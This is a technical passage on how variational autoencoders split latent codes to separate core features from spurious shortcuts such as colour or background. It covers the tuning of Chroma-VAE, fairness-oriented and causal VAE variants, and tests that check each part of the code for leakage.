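Even β = 1 does not reliably remove duplicates. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* tested VAEs on images of one blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A VAE with β = 1 spread these two factors over four dimensions, and one with β = 150 used two. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) measured how much the dimensions of trained models repeat each other. On images of computer-drawn rooms, it classified wall colour and object colour as redundantly stored in all four VAE variants it compared. The comparison with Chroma-VAE is loose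 because these models had no label loss to favour one part of the code, but colour is the kind of feature that Chroma-VAE has to keep in one part of the code.

Shortcuts that fill many pixels, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, are the hardest case, because the scenery that z1 leaves out goes into z2. Forests are on average greener than lakes, so a dimension of z2 that stores greenness also reveals the type of background. The encoder could avoid this by storing how green each forest is relative to other forests, and each lake relative to other lakes, but that would lower the loss by at most about 0.69 nats per image. An error of 0.1 in each of the 12,288 values of a 64 × 64 colour image adds 61 nats, so even a small gain in sharpness lowers the loss more than removing the duplicate information about background type. Consistent with this, Pal and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of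 11.2%, against 23.9% for ERM, when they trained Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds images of that size without any conflicting examples.

### The weight of the label loss

Yang and colleagues do not report the value of λ, so anyone repeating their experiments has to look for it in their code or choose a new one. The choice may matter a good deal, and the table of colour storage shows one reason. If colour settles in z2 early in training, the model must pass through a state in which both parts of the latent code hold colour to reach the best solution, and with λ = 1 that state is worse than leaving colour in z2.

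The label loss can overcome this obstacle from the start only if its weight λ is above about 1.6. This rough estimate assumes one Gaussian dimension per feature and a label head that takes the noisy code. A faint copy of the colour in z1, of size r, adds r²/2 to the KL term. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in ColoredMNIST, so the copy lowers the label loss by about 0.32 × r². The weighted drop in label loss exceeds the added KL only if λ is above 0.5/0.32.

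If λ is too large, z1 starts to encode the digit's shape as well as its colour. Once z1 holds the colour, adding a faint copy of the shape lowers the label loss by only 0.045 × r², because shape adds little information about the label beyond what colour provides. When λ is above 11, however, even this small reduction outweighs the KL penalty. For a core feature that determines the label and a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time, the same calculation gives a narrower range of suitable λ, from about 1.2 to 5.

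Real encoders have many dimensions and are far from linear, so these numbers are not recommendations. They are still a reason to try values of λ in the low single digits first, and to be more careful with λ when the labels are clean. The numbers also depend on the reconstruction loss being a sum over pixels. If a program takes the mean over pixels and leaves the other terms unchanged, the label loss becomes hundreds or thousands of times stronger relative to the reconstruction loss.

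### Code size and the share of z1

Yang and colleagues first choose the total size of the code, aiming for good reconstructions, and then choose z1's share of it. This order makes sense because no split can put a core feature in z2 if the whole code lacks it. The table gives their settings.

| Dataset | Dimensions in total | Share of z1 | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 32 | a quarter | 8 | 24 |
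| CelebA | 128 | a half | 64 | 64 |
| MNIST-Fashion Dominoes | 8 | a half | 4 | 4 |
| Chest X-rays | 128 | a half | 64 | 64 |

(MNIST-Fashion Dominoes joins a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut, to a picture of a garment. The CelebA settings apply both to the task with gender as the shortcut and to the one with the blue square.)

The number of dimensions in z1 does not determine how much information it holds, so z1 can have eight dimensions for a choice between red and green, or 64 for whether a blue square is present, even though these properties seem to need fewer. A small z1 makes it harder to store many properties but sets no fixed limit. This is presumably why giving z1 half of the latent code can work for shortcuts as simple as the blue square, and why giving it a small share does not guarantee that it excludes the core feature.

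When the share of the latent code that receives the label loss is zero, the model is an ordinary VAE, which offers no protection against the shortcut. When the share is one, z2 is empty, so the final classifier can only guess.

If z1 gets too large a share of the latent code, it also encodes the core feature, and if its share is too small, part of the shortcut stays in z2. Both errors are visible in partial reconstructions, in which random noise replaces one part of the code before decoding. When z1 is too large, images decoded from z1 start to resemble the original digit or face, while images decoded from z2 lose some of that resemblance. When z1 is too small, images decoded from z2 keep the original colour, which should vary with the noise in z1.

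With the settings in the table, Yang and colleagues got roughly the pattern they wanted. On ColoredMNIST, images decoded from z1 kept the colour of the original but not the digit, and those decoded from z2 kept the digit while the colour varied. The results on chest X-rays were less clear. Images decoded from z2 resembled the original more closely than those from z1, especially near the centre, but only by degree, and the final classifier performed poorly.

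### The KL weight

On ColoredMNIST, raising β from 1 to 100 reduced the accuracy of the classifier on z2 under reversed colours from 72.4% to chance, even though a larger β penalises duplicates more heavily.

Yang and colleagues blame the correlation between colour and shape. Träuble and colleagues provide some support for this, since even the best of the 180 models they trained on strongly correlated factors mixed those factors. But mixing would have left some colour in z2, and the scores showed no sign of any, so it seems more likely that z2 lost the shape.

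Research on posterior collapse, in which dimensions of the code fall back to the prior and stop carrying information, explains how this could happen. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for Gaussian decoders in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. The whole code collapses once β times the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, the variance of the images along the direction in which they vary most. They tested this on clothing images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, with a decoder variance of 1. The predicted threshold was β ≈ 22, and the KL term reached zero at about that value.

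Some dimensions can collapse well before that point. In the linear model of *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022), each direction in the data has its own threshold, and the latent code loses the directions with the least variance first as β grows. For a digit with 100 bright pixels, a switch between red and green changes all of them, which gives that direction a variance of 50. A stroke of 10 pixels that is present in half the digits, such as the one that turns a 4 into a 9, has a variance of only 1.25. If the decoder's variance is 1, the code would keep colour up to β = 50 but the stroke only up to β = 1.25. Real digits and nonlinear networks will not follow these numbers closely, but this order is a problem for a method that has to keep the shape and discard the colour.

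*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* found a similar order in a nonlinear model. It trained the model on images of white shapes that varied in position, size, outline and rotation, and slowly raised the amount of information the code could carry. At 3.1 nats, only the position was right in the reconstructions. The size was right at 7.3 nats, the outline at 15.4 and the rotation at 23.8. The outline, which is the property a digit classifier most needs, was therefore one of the later ones to appear.

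Pal and colleagues, in contrast, got better results with a larger β. Their method adds noise during training to the dimensions that correlate most with the label, without splitting the code. On ColoredMNIST with reversed colours, it scored about 10% when β was small and approached 75% once β reached 1. They say that with a small β, the correlation with the label was spread over many dimensions, so it was unclear which ones should receive the noise. Together, the two experiments suggest a middle range for β, since colour spreads through the code when β is too low and shape is missing from it when β is too high.

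One can't read that range off a published β, because the effect of β depends on how the reconstruction loss is computed. Li and colleagues show that multiplying β by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the decoder's variance by that factor, apart from the overall scale of the loss. Pal and colleagues' published algorithm sums the squared errors in each image, while their implementation notes for photographs describe a mean per pixel. For 64 × 64 images, these differ by a factor of thousands. The KL term of each dimension is a safer guide. If most dimensions of z2 have a KL term near zero and the reconstructions have lost the core feature, β is too large for the loss in use.

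### Tuning without group labels

The usual way to tune a classifier is to keep the setting with the best validation accuracy. If the validation data have the same shortcut as the training data, this can pick the worst setting. On ColoredMNIST, a classifier on z2 that uses only shape can reach at most 75% on such data, but one that uses leaked colour can reach 90%. Choosing the share of z1 by validation accuracy would therefore favour leakage. (It would have worked for β, but only because none of the three models seems to have had much colour in z2.)

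Group labels on a validation set would solve the problem, but someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't label the groups. Researchers often use these labels even when their method doesn't need them for training. Pal and colleagues, for instance, chose models by worst-group validation accuracy in their experiments with pretrained image features.

Some signals are available without group labels:

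- **Reconstructions from the whole code.** They help to choose the total size and β, provided that one looks at the core feature itself. The average error can be low even if every 4 looks like a 9.
- **The accuracy of the label head on z1.** It should be close to that of an ordinary classifier. If it is much lower, z1 has probably missed part of the shortcut.
- **The accuracy of a classifier on z2.** Some drop is a good sign when the shortcut is strong. With the blue square, on data like the training set, the label head scored 99.6% and the classifier on z2 scored 95.6%, the same as a classifier trained without the shortcut. If z2 did as well as z1, leakage would be the likely reason.
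- **Partial reconstructions.** They show which properties each part controls, though someone has to decide which of those properties are core.

None of these is enough alone. A drop in accuracy from z1 to z2 can also mean that z2 has lost the core feature, and the 95.6% would be hard to interpret without the shortcut-free classifier for comparison. Training each setting with several random seeds is also worthwhile, because the seed mattered a lot in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues.

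Yang and colleagues say that their method is not very sensitive to its settings. They base this on a comparison of code sizes and shares, which is useful evidence that neither needs an exact value. But their results vary with β from near the 75% limit down to guessing, and they report no comparison for λ. Their evidence also doesn't show that settings carry over between datasets. The same code size and share worked for the blue square on CelebA but did badly on the chest X-rays.

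## Using attribute labels or several environments to fix the split

Chroma-VAE trains on images and class labels alone, so the feature that ends up in z1 depends on the size of z1 and the weights in the loss. Adding attribute or environment labels makes the outcome less sensitive to those settings. Attribute labels give the value of the spurious feature for each image, such as the background behind a bird. Environment labels only identify the source of each image, and they help if the link between class and spurious feature differs between sources.

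### When the spurious feature is labelled

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Flexibly Fair VAE for classifiers that must not depend on attributes such as age or gender. It works just as well for any other labelled shortcut. As in Chroma-VAE, the code has two parts and the decoder rebuilds the image from both. But here one part, z1, has to predict the spurious attribute a, and the class label is not used until the encoder is trained.

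Training maximises

E[log p(x | z1, z2)] + α × E[log p(a | z1)] − γ × TC − KL(q(z1, z2 | x) ‖ p(z1, z2))

The reconstruction term is the same as in the ELBO. The next term trains z1 to predict the attribute. If there are several attributes, each has its own dimension of z1, whose value is the log-odds that the attribute is present.

TC, the total correlation, is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and the distribution they would have if z2 and every dimension of z1 were independent of each other. Dimensions within z2 may still depend on one another, because nobody needs to remove them separately. The last term is the usual penalty on information. Because z1 has no noise and a uniform prior, this penalty in effect applies only to z2, so a second copy of the attribute in z2 is penalised by both this term and the TC term.

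With clean labels, Chroma-VAE's label loss pulls the core feature into z1 along with the spurious one. Predicting the attribute instead of the class solves this problem. Once z1 encodes the background, information about the bird doesn't help predict the background, so the prediction term no longer pulls that information into z1.

The total correlation is too hard to compute directly, so Creager and colleagues estimate it with an adversary:

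1. Encode a batch of images.
2. Make fake codes by shuffling z2 and each dimension of z1 separately across the batch. Each piece is still realistic, but the pieces no longer belong together.
3. Train a discriminator to tell real codes from fake ones.
4. Use the discriminator's average log-odds on the real codes as the estimate of TC, and train the encoder to lower it.

After training, one removes an attribute by deleting its dimension or replacing it with random noise, and then trains a classifier on the rest of the code. Using noise keeps the code the same length, so the decoder still works. The same encoder can be used to remove any combination of attributes, and it takes only the image as input, so new images don't need attribute labels.

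The main experiment uses small pictures of white shapes on black. Creager and colleagues sampled them so that shape was correlated with horizontal position, and trained the encoder with labels for shape and size. They then deleted the shape dimension and trained a classifier to predict whether the object was on the left or the right. Their measure was the demographic parity gap, the difference in how often the classifier predicts "right" for the two values of the attribute:

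gap = |P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0)|

The Flexibly Fair VAE removed nearly all of this gap and lost very little accuracy. VAEs trained without attribute labels reduced it by at most about 0.05, even after Creager and colleagues deleted the dimension most correlated with shape. Most of the improvement therefore came from the attribute labels. In a further comparison, the separation score was best when α was much larger than γ, and training was unstable when γ was large and α was small.

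Results on CelebA were mixed. The task was to predict heavy makeup without relying on gender, eyeglasses or chubbiness, and for some subgroups the model found no solution with a small gap. The adversary did not scale to these images, so Creager and colleagues switched to a different estimate of TC.

In the CelebA experiment, classifiers trained on the encoder's noiseless means were more accurate than those trained on random codes, but their parity gaps were much larger. This matters for every method that splits a code, and it fits the earlier calculation that a trace too faint to matter in a noisy code can still be read perfectly from its mean.

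### What the dependence penalties detect

Total correlation is one of several penalties for dependence between parts of a code. With a single attribute it equals the mutual information between z1 and z2:

I(z1; z2) = KL(p(z1, z2) ‖ p(z1) × p(z2))

This is the number of nats (or bits) that one part reveals about the other. It is zero only if the parts are independent.

Distance correlation compares how far apart each pair of images is in z1 with how far apart the same pair is in z2. The calculation centres both tables of distances so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies the tables entry by entry, and takes the mean. Scaling the result by the spread of each table gives a number between 0 and 1, which is high if images that are close in z1 tend to be close in z2.

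Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions, here the codes z2 of images with the attribute and of images without it:

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 × E[k(u, v)]

The codes u and u′ come from images with the attribute, and v and v′ come from images without it. The function k measures how similar two codes are, usually with a Gaussian that decreases with the distance between them. If z2 contains no information about the attribute, codes from different sets are on average as similar as codes from the same set, and the result is zero.

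All these measures detect dependence that ordinary correlation misses. Suppose z1 is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and z2 is its square. Their correlation is zero, although z1 determines z2. With unlimited data, mutual information and distance correlation are positive here, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel detects any difference between distributions, including a difference in spread.

In practice they have different weak points:

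| Penalty | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, estimated by an adversary | Real codes and shuffled codes | Any pattern the adversary fails to learn |
| Distance correlation | Distances in z1 and distances in z2 | Traces that are small next to the rest of z2 |
| MMD | z2 with and without the attribute | The same, and patterns much finer or coarser than the kernel |

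Scale is the main problem with distance correlation and MMD. Suppose the means in z2 have 24 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and one further dimension that is 0.1 for red digits and −0.1 for green ones. Two images are typically about 7 apart, and a difference in colour adds only 0.003. Both measures therefore barely change, even though the mutual information with colour is one bit. Rescaling each dimension first helps. It is also important to apply the penalty to the input of the final classifier. If that input is the mean, a penalty on the noisy code leaves the trace of colour in the mean.

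A separate network trained to recover the attribute is a useful second check for leakage. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, reports the accuracy of such a network alongside MMD. In that dataset, always guessing the more common value is right about 74% of the time, so an accuracy of 74% would mean no detectable leakage.

### When independence is the wrong goal

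Even a penalty that makes the two parts of the latent code fully independent can do harm. Funke and colleagues proved that if the core and spurious features are correlated, independent parts can't both describe their features completely. This can make a classifier much worse, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a dataset has equally many waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of each on the matching background. If z2 is independent of the background, a classifier on z2 must predict "waterbird" for the same share q of images over water as over land. Waterbirds make up 95% of the images over water and 5% of those over land, so the classifier is wrong on at least 95% − q of the images over water and q − 5% of those over land. These bounds average 45% whatever q is, so the classifier's accuracy on such data can't exceed 55%, even though the bird alone determines the label.

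The experiment with white shapes did not really test this conflict. Under the published sampling formula, shape and position are only weakly correlated, and by the same argument the conflict would lower accuracy by at most about four points. The Flexibly Fair VAE's small drop in accuracy there is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on Waterbirds.

A better goal, in line with the remedy of Funke and colleagues, is to make z2 independent of the background within each class, so that it does not reveal the background among waterbirds or among landbirds. A perfect classifier meets this condition, which the fairness literature calls equalised odds when it applies to predictions. But enforcing it requires conflicting examples. In a fully correlated training set, each class has only one background, so there are no different backgrounds for a within-class penalty to compare, while an unconditional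 penalty would remove all information about the class from z2.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, try another way out. They add a separate code for information that the class and the attribute share. Their model needs labels for both, and has four parts:

- a class code and an attribute code, one for each label
- a shared code, which helps to predict both labels
- a remainder for everything else in the image

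One classifier predicts the class from the class code and the shared code, and another predicts the attribute from the attribute code and the shared code. Two adversarial classifiers are trained on the opposite pairings, one predicting the attribute from the class code alone and the other predicting the class from the attribute code alone. The encoder and the adversaries take turns training, and the encoder is trained to make the adversaries' predictions as uncertain as possible. Another loss term keeps the shared code from encoding all the information about both labels.

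In photographs of faces, where smiling was the class and gender was the attribute, the shared code encoded makeup and moustaches. Swapping both the attribute code and the shared code between two photographs changed the gender and added makeup or a moustache to match.

The most relevant test used coloured digits with a 95% link between digit and colour in training and none at test. Ma and colleagues report that their model reached 86.7% accuracy, against 74.4% for the Flexibly Fair VAE and 80.7% for the best of the other methods. Its violation of equalised odds was 0.141, against 0.190 for the Flexibly Fair VAE. On four datasets with weaker or natural correlations, their model always had the best accuracy and the smallest violation of equalised odds, but never the smallest demographic parity gap. One would expect this from a method that no longer aims for complete independence.

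The theory behind it is less convincing than the scores. The stated goal is that predictions of class and attribute share no information once the shared code is known:

I(Ŷ; Ŝ | shared code) = 0

where Ŷ and Ŝ are the two predictions. The training loss replaces this quantity with a lower bound, which ignores the shared code, and pushing down a lower bound does not guarantee that the quantity itself falls. In effect, the loss asks the class code to reveal nothing about the attribute, as older methods do, and exempts the shared code from this demand.

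For the birds, a class code without any information about the background is therefore still limited to 55% accuracy on the training distribution. Any further accuracy has to come from the shared code, which then contains information about the background. That makes sense for makeup, which is relevant to gender. But a bird and a lake share no visual feature and are linked only by how the images were collected. The shared code could represent the bird, the lake or a mixture, and the final classifier uses it in every case.

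### How a varying prior identifies the factors

If nobody has labelled the attribute, the theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies: a plain VAE can't tell the true factors from a mixture of them. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gets around this by letting the prior depend on an observed variable u, such as the environment, the class or both:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × p(z₂ | u) × … × p(zₙ | u)

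Here z₁ to zₙ are single dimensions of the code. The model learns how each dimension's distribution changes with u, and the KL term compares the encoder's output for an image with the prior for that image's u.

The earlier example with colour a and slant b shows why this helps. With a single standard normal prior, no data can rule out the mixtures a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2. In a second environment where the variance of a is 4 and that of b is still 1, the true factors remain independent, but the covariance of a′ and b′ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A model that uses the mixtures can then no longer match the data if its prior treats the dimensions as independent in both environments.

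This doesn't work if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change between environments, because a′ and b′ then stay independent in every environment. The theory makes an exception for this case.

The basic theorem guarantees that the model recovers certain functions of the factors (for a Gaussian, the value and its square) up to a linear map, which may still mix them. With stronger assumptions, the model recovers the factors themselves, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Colour may then appear in any dimension, with its values stretched or reversed, but that dimension will not also encode slant. The proofs cover only continuous data, since a corrigendum withdrew the claim about discrete data.

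The number of values of u severely limits how many dimensions the theorem can cover. For n dimensions whose distributions each have k varying parameters, the theorem requires nk + 1 distinct values with sufficiently different effects. If the mean and variance of every dimension vary, a code with 32 dimensions needs 65 values. Combining three hospitals with two classes gives six values, enough for only two dimensions. A variable with many values, such as the date of a scan, may allow more dimensions if the distributions change with it.

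The factors also have to be independent for each value of u. In ColoredMNIST, shape and colour are correlated within an environment, so u cannot be the environment alone. They are independent given both the environment and the final label, because the colour is chosen based on that label. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that real factors may still depend on each other given the class and the environment, and they extend the theory to priors that allow this.

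Even a perfect recovery does not show which dimension is the core feature, since the order is arbitrary. Several environments can help here too, as a small example from Lu and colleagues shows. A core feature c causes an outcome y, and y in turn causes a spurious feature s:

y = c + noise, s = y + noise

Let c and the noise in y each have variance 1, and let the noise in s have variance v, which depends on the environment. The best linear prediction of y from c has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. The best linear prediction from s has a coefficient of 2/(2 + v), which is 0.8 when v = 0.5 and 0.5 when v = 2. The core feature is therefore the one whose coefficient stays the same across environments.

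### The Latent Causal Invariant Model

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, combine the varying prior with a split code. Their causal graph has these arrows:

- The environment affects a hidden common cause, the core factor and the spurious factor.
- The hidden cause affects both factors, which is why they are correlated.
- Both factors produce the image.
- Only the core factor produces the label.

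In an example with cats and dogs, the environment is the photographer and the hidden cause is the time and weather of the outing. One photographer may go out on sunny mornings and find mostly dogs on grass, while another goes out on snowy evenings and finds mostly cats in snow. Animals and scenery therefore occur together at different rates for different photographers. All photographers share the same p(x | z1, z2), which describes how a scene z1 and an animal z2 produce a picture x, and the same p(y | z2), which describes how the animal determines the label y.

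Training therefore fits one VAE to all environments, with a shared decoder and a shared label predictor on z2, but a different prior and encoder for each environment. A test image comes from an unknown environment, so none of the encoders is right for it. Sun and colleagues instead solve a small optimisation problem for each test image to find the code from which the shared decoder best reproduces it, then apply the label predictor to the z2 in that code.

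They prove that a model that matches the data in every environment recovers the core factor without any of the spurious factor mixed in, up to the order of its dimensions and simple changes to each one, and that it recovers the true rule for the label. The proof assumes:

- The factors determine the image one-to-one, apart from added noise.
- The hidden cause has R possible values, and the factors are independent given that value.
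- There are at least R environments, and they differ enough from each other.

The number of environments times R must also exceed the number of varying parameters in either part of the code. *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, a later version of the work by Sun, Wu and colleagues, adds that recovery is impossible if one factor determines the other, as in fully correlated data.

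The most direct evidence comes from a simulation, where Sun and colleagues knew the true factors and could measure their correlation with the recovered ones. For the core factor, the correlation was 0.71 when they pooled all data as if from one source, and 0.84 with either three or five environments. For the spurious factor, it was 0.41 with pooled data, 0.63 with three environments and 0.71 with five. Knowing the environments clearly improved recovery but did not make it complete.

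Another test used a version of ColoredMNIST with two environments, in which colour agreed with the label 95% and 99% of the time. The paper's model reached 96.6% accuracy and ordinary training reached 91.9%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, reached 92.9%. The usual 75% ceiling does not apply because this version has no flipped labels. Two environments are also too few for the theorem to cover most codes. If the mean and variance of each dimension vary, the theorem covers only codes with one core dimension and one spurious dimension.

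The results on photographs are weaker. For cats and dogs on grass or snow, training with eight environments raised accuracy from 60.3% with ordinary training to 63.2%, and training with fourteen raised it from 59.3% to 66.4%. Sun and colleagues also made 120 new images by placing the animal from one photograph in the scene of another, the kind of change the method is meant to handle. Their model classified 55% of these correctly, compared with 49% or 50% for the other methods and about 50% for guessing. With so few images, a lead of this size could easily be chance.

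### The Causal Semantic Generative model

Many datasets come from only one environment. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, use nearly the same causal graph and show that one environment can be enough to separate the core and spurious factors under certain conditions. In their Causal Semantic Generative model, the two factors are correlated and both produce the image, but only the core factor produces the label. The correlation may change in a new environment, while the way the factors produce the image and label stays the same.

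The spurious factor has no arrow to the label, so the two factors play different roles and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not apply. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model matches the joint distribution of images and labels exactly, its core code holds the same information as the true core factor, with nothing mixed in from the spurious factor. This holds because the spurious factor varies even when the core factor is fixed, so mixing it into the core code would make that code a noisier basis for predicting the label. The spurious code may still contain some of the core feature, but this does not harm the classifier, which uses only the core code.

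The proof assumes unlimited data, a one-to-one map from factors to images with added noise, and a smooth joint distribution of the factors that is positive everywhere. The positivity condition excludes data in which every desk is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom.

Liu and colleagues also change the prior at test time. A badly written digit might be a 3 or a 5, and the best guess depends on which is more common in the context. With a prior learned from biased data, that guess would rely on the correlation in those data. Their variant for new environments therefore replaces p(z1, z2) with p(z1) × p(z2), which keeps the frequency of each factor but treats the two as independent.

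In their main controlled experiment, the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In training they shifted zeros about 5 pixels to the left and ones about 5 pixels to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. They then tested on digits in the normal position, and on digits with random shifts around it:

| Method | Digits not shifted | Digits shifted at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.9% | 47.8% |
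| Causal Semantic Generative model | 81.4% | 61.7% |
| The same with an independent prior | 82.6% | 62.3% |

The theorem can't fully explain the large improvement. A zero would have to land five standard deviations from its average position to end up right of centre, which happens about 3 times in 10 million, so the training data were effectively fully correlated. Liu and colleagues credit the variety of positions within each class. The choice of network and training method probably mattered too, and these may not help with other shortcuts.

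Both causal models assume that the spurious feature gives no further information about the label once the core feature is known. The standard ColoredMNIST violates this assumption because a quarter of its labels are flipped and the colour follows the flipped label, so colour adds 0.412 bits of information about the label beyond what shape provides. To fit the data perfectly, a model of this kind would have to put colour into its core code. Sun and colleagues left the flips out of their main test because they consider such data outside the scope of their model.

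### Which assumptions one can test

The same violation can occur in data from several hospitals. If doctors at one hospital label a faint shadow as pneumonia and doctors at another do not, the hospital predicts the label even among patients with identical lungs. To check for this, a single panel of radiologists can grade a few hundred images from each hospital. If images with the same grade have clearly different label rates at different hospitals, either the assumption is wrong, and the core code may include information about the hospital, or the panel missed something that the original doctors saw.

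Several other assumptions allow a direct check:

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| Enough environments | Count the values of u and compare them with nk + 1 |
| Environments differ in the link between class and shortcut | Label the shortcut in a sample from each and compare the rates |
| Neither factor determines the other | Look for conflicting examples |
| Factors are independent given u | Label both features in a sample and measure their correlation for each value of u |

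Most of these checks require labels for the shortcut. Someone who has them for a few hundred images may prefer to label the rest and train a Flexibly Fair VAE, which avoids most of the assumptions about environments.

Other assumptions can't be confirmed from the training data. One is that the image determines the factors. If a VAE's decoder omits a faint shadow on a lung, healthy and diseased lungs produce the same reconstruction, and the theorems no longer apply to that model even if the shadow is visible in the original. Another is that images arise in the same way in places where nobody has collected data yet. A new scanner may produce artefacts that no latent code learned from the old scanners can represent.

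Two experiments can still expose a failure. One is to train the model several times with different random seeds. If the theory holds, the core codes from different runs should differ only by the transformations it permits. If they differ in other ways, at least one run has not found the true factors. The other is to train on all but one environment and measure accuracy on the one left out. This requires at least one more environment than the method itself, so someone with data from only two hospitals cannot do it.

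## Checking what each part of the code contains

A trained model can reach a low loss and still encode a digit's colour in z2 or its shape in z1. Several tests can reveal this before anyone trains the final classifier. The quickest require only looking at images, while the most sensitive require labels for the spurious feature on at least a few hundred images.

### Partial reconstructions

Yang and colleagues rely mainly on partial reconstructions:

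1. Encode an image and take the means of z1 and z2.
2. Keep z1, draw z2 from the standard normal prior, and decode. Repeat with fresh noise to get many samples.
3. Do the same with z2 fixed and z1 random.

A property that all the samples share comes from the part of the code that stayed fixed. On the faces with a blue square, the separation was close to ideal. With z1 fixed, the samples showed different people with various hair colours, but all of them had the square if the original did. With z2 fixed, the samples looked like the original person, including the blond hair, but only some had the square.

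For one face, none of the printed samples from z2 has the square, and Yang and colleagues remark that it can appear with small probability. An occasional square is not a sign of leakage, because a random z1 should sometimes produce one even if z2 contains no information about the square. About 15% of CelebA faces are blond, so if the training set kept that share, about 13% of its images had the square, and roughly one sample in eight should have it too. Leakage would make the square appear more often when the original image had it than when it didn't. A few hundred samples of each kind are enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which is too small to notice in a dozen faces.

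In another CelebA task, the label is whether a face is attractive and the shortcut is whether it is smiling. When z1 was fixed for an attractive face without a smile, none of the samples smiled. When z2 was fixed instead, only some did, so z1 controls the smile. It is less clear from the pictures that z2 kept the core feature, because no single visible detail makes a face attractive.

The main limitation is that the samples show only what the decoder uses. If both parts hold the colour of a digit, the decoder may take it from z1 alone. The colour then varies with the noise in z1, as it should, but a classifier could still find it in z2. The samples also don't show a trace in the means that is too faint to affect the decoder's output.

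### Heatmaps

Yang and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the means of z1 and z2 instead of a classifier's output, which gives one heatmap for each part. In their example with the blue square, the z1 heatmap highlighted the area around the square, and the z2 heatmap highlighted the rest of the picture, including some of the hair. Heat on the square in the z2 heatmap would have suggested that information about the square had leaked into z2.

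A heatmap shows where a feature is, so it can't separate two features that occupy the same pixels, like the colour and shape of a digit. Müller and colleagues had this problem with an ordinary hair-colour classifier on CelebA. Its heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, but none made it obvious that the classifier was using gender as a shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this more systematically. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs with one of three artificial shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already knew what to look for, but worked less well for the blur. They also gave false alarms, highlighting a tag or pattern that the classifier did not rely on. Grad-CAM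 was not among the four heatmap methods in the study, and the heatmaps explained classifiers rather than parts of a code, so the results apply only loosely here. The study's advice to compute the maps on images that contain the suspected shortcut still applies.

### The colour-flip test

If one can edit the shortcut, a direct comparison is possible. Yang and colleagues copied the ColoredMNIST training set and swapped red and green in every image. For each dimension j of the code, they then measured how far the mean moved between an image x and its recoloured copy x′:

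dⱼ = average over images of |μⱼ(x) − μⱼ(x′)|

The dimensions of z2 moved less than those of z1, which they take as evidence that z2 contains little colour. This evidence is weak, because small shifts in many dimensions can add up. Suppose that recolouring shifts each of the 24 dimensions of z2 by 0.4 standard deviations, always in the same direction, and that the dimensions are otherwise independent and normally distributed. A classifier can then guess the colour with 58% accuracy from one dimension and 84% accuracy from all 24. It therefore helps to divide each dⱼ by that dimension's standard deviation and to look at the total as well as the largest value.

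Since the digit is the same in both images, only the colour can cause the shift. The test is therefore suitable even for a fully correlated training set, provided the encoder can handle combinations it has never seen. Träuble and colleagues provide some evidence that this is possible. One of their VAEs could encode and reconstruct scenes with combinations of object size and viewing angle that had zero probability in training.

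The drawback is that few shortcuts are as easy to edit as a colour. One can paste a blue square onto any face, or a cut-out bird onto a new background, but it is hard to change a chest X-ray into the image another hospital's scanner would have produced.

The same idea works on the final classifier. Adebayo and colleagues start with images that lack the shortcut and that the model does not assign to the class the shortcut indicates. They add the shortcut to these images and measure how many switch to that class. They regard a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switch, and as free of it if fewer than 10% do.

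### Latent traversals

The tests so far require the person running them to know the shortcut, or at least to recognise it in a few samples. Müller and colleagues' method, which builds on their two rankings of a VAE's dimensions, is meant for shortcuts that nobody has noticed yet.

The first ranking uses the Wasserstein distance, which for a single dimension is the average distance the values of one class would have to move to match the distribution of another. With more than two classes, the ranking uses the largest distance between any pair. The second ranking sums the absolute weights that connect each dimension to the classes in a linear classifier. This ranking is fair only if the dimensions have similar spreads, because a dimension with a small spread needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

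A person then looks at the top few dimensions. For each one, the decoder generates a series of images in which that dimension goes from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset while the others stay fixed. To check the decoder, the person also looks at the real images with the most extreme values of that dimension.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by class distance | Rank by classifier weight |
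|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ASVspoof (real and fake speech) | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The shortcut in the lemon photographs was new. The dataset has 2,533 pictures in three classes: good lemons, bad lemons and empty backgrounds. Changing one dimension of the code changed the zoom, and the real photographs at the two ends of that dimension confirmed that bad lemons mostly appear in close-up and good ones from further away. A classifier could therefore grade lemons by how much of the frame they fill.

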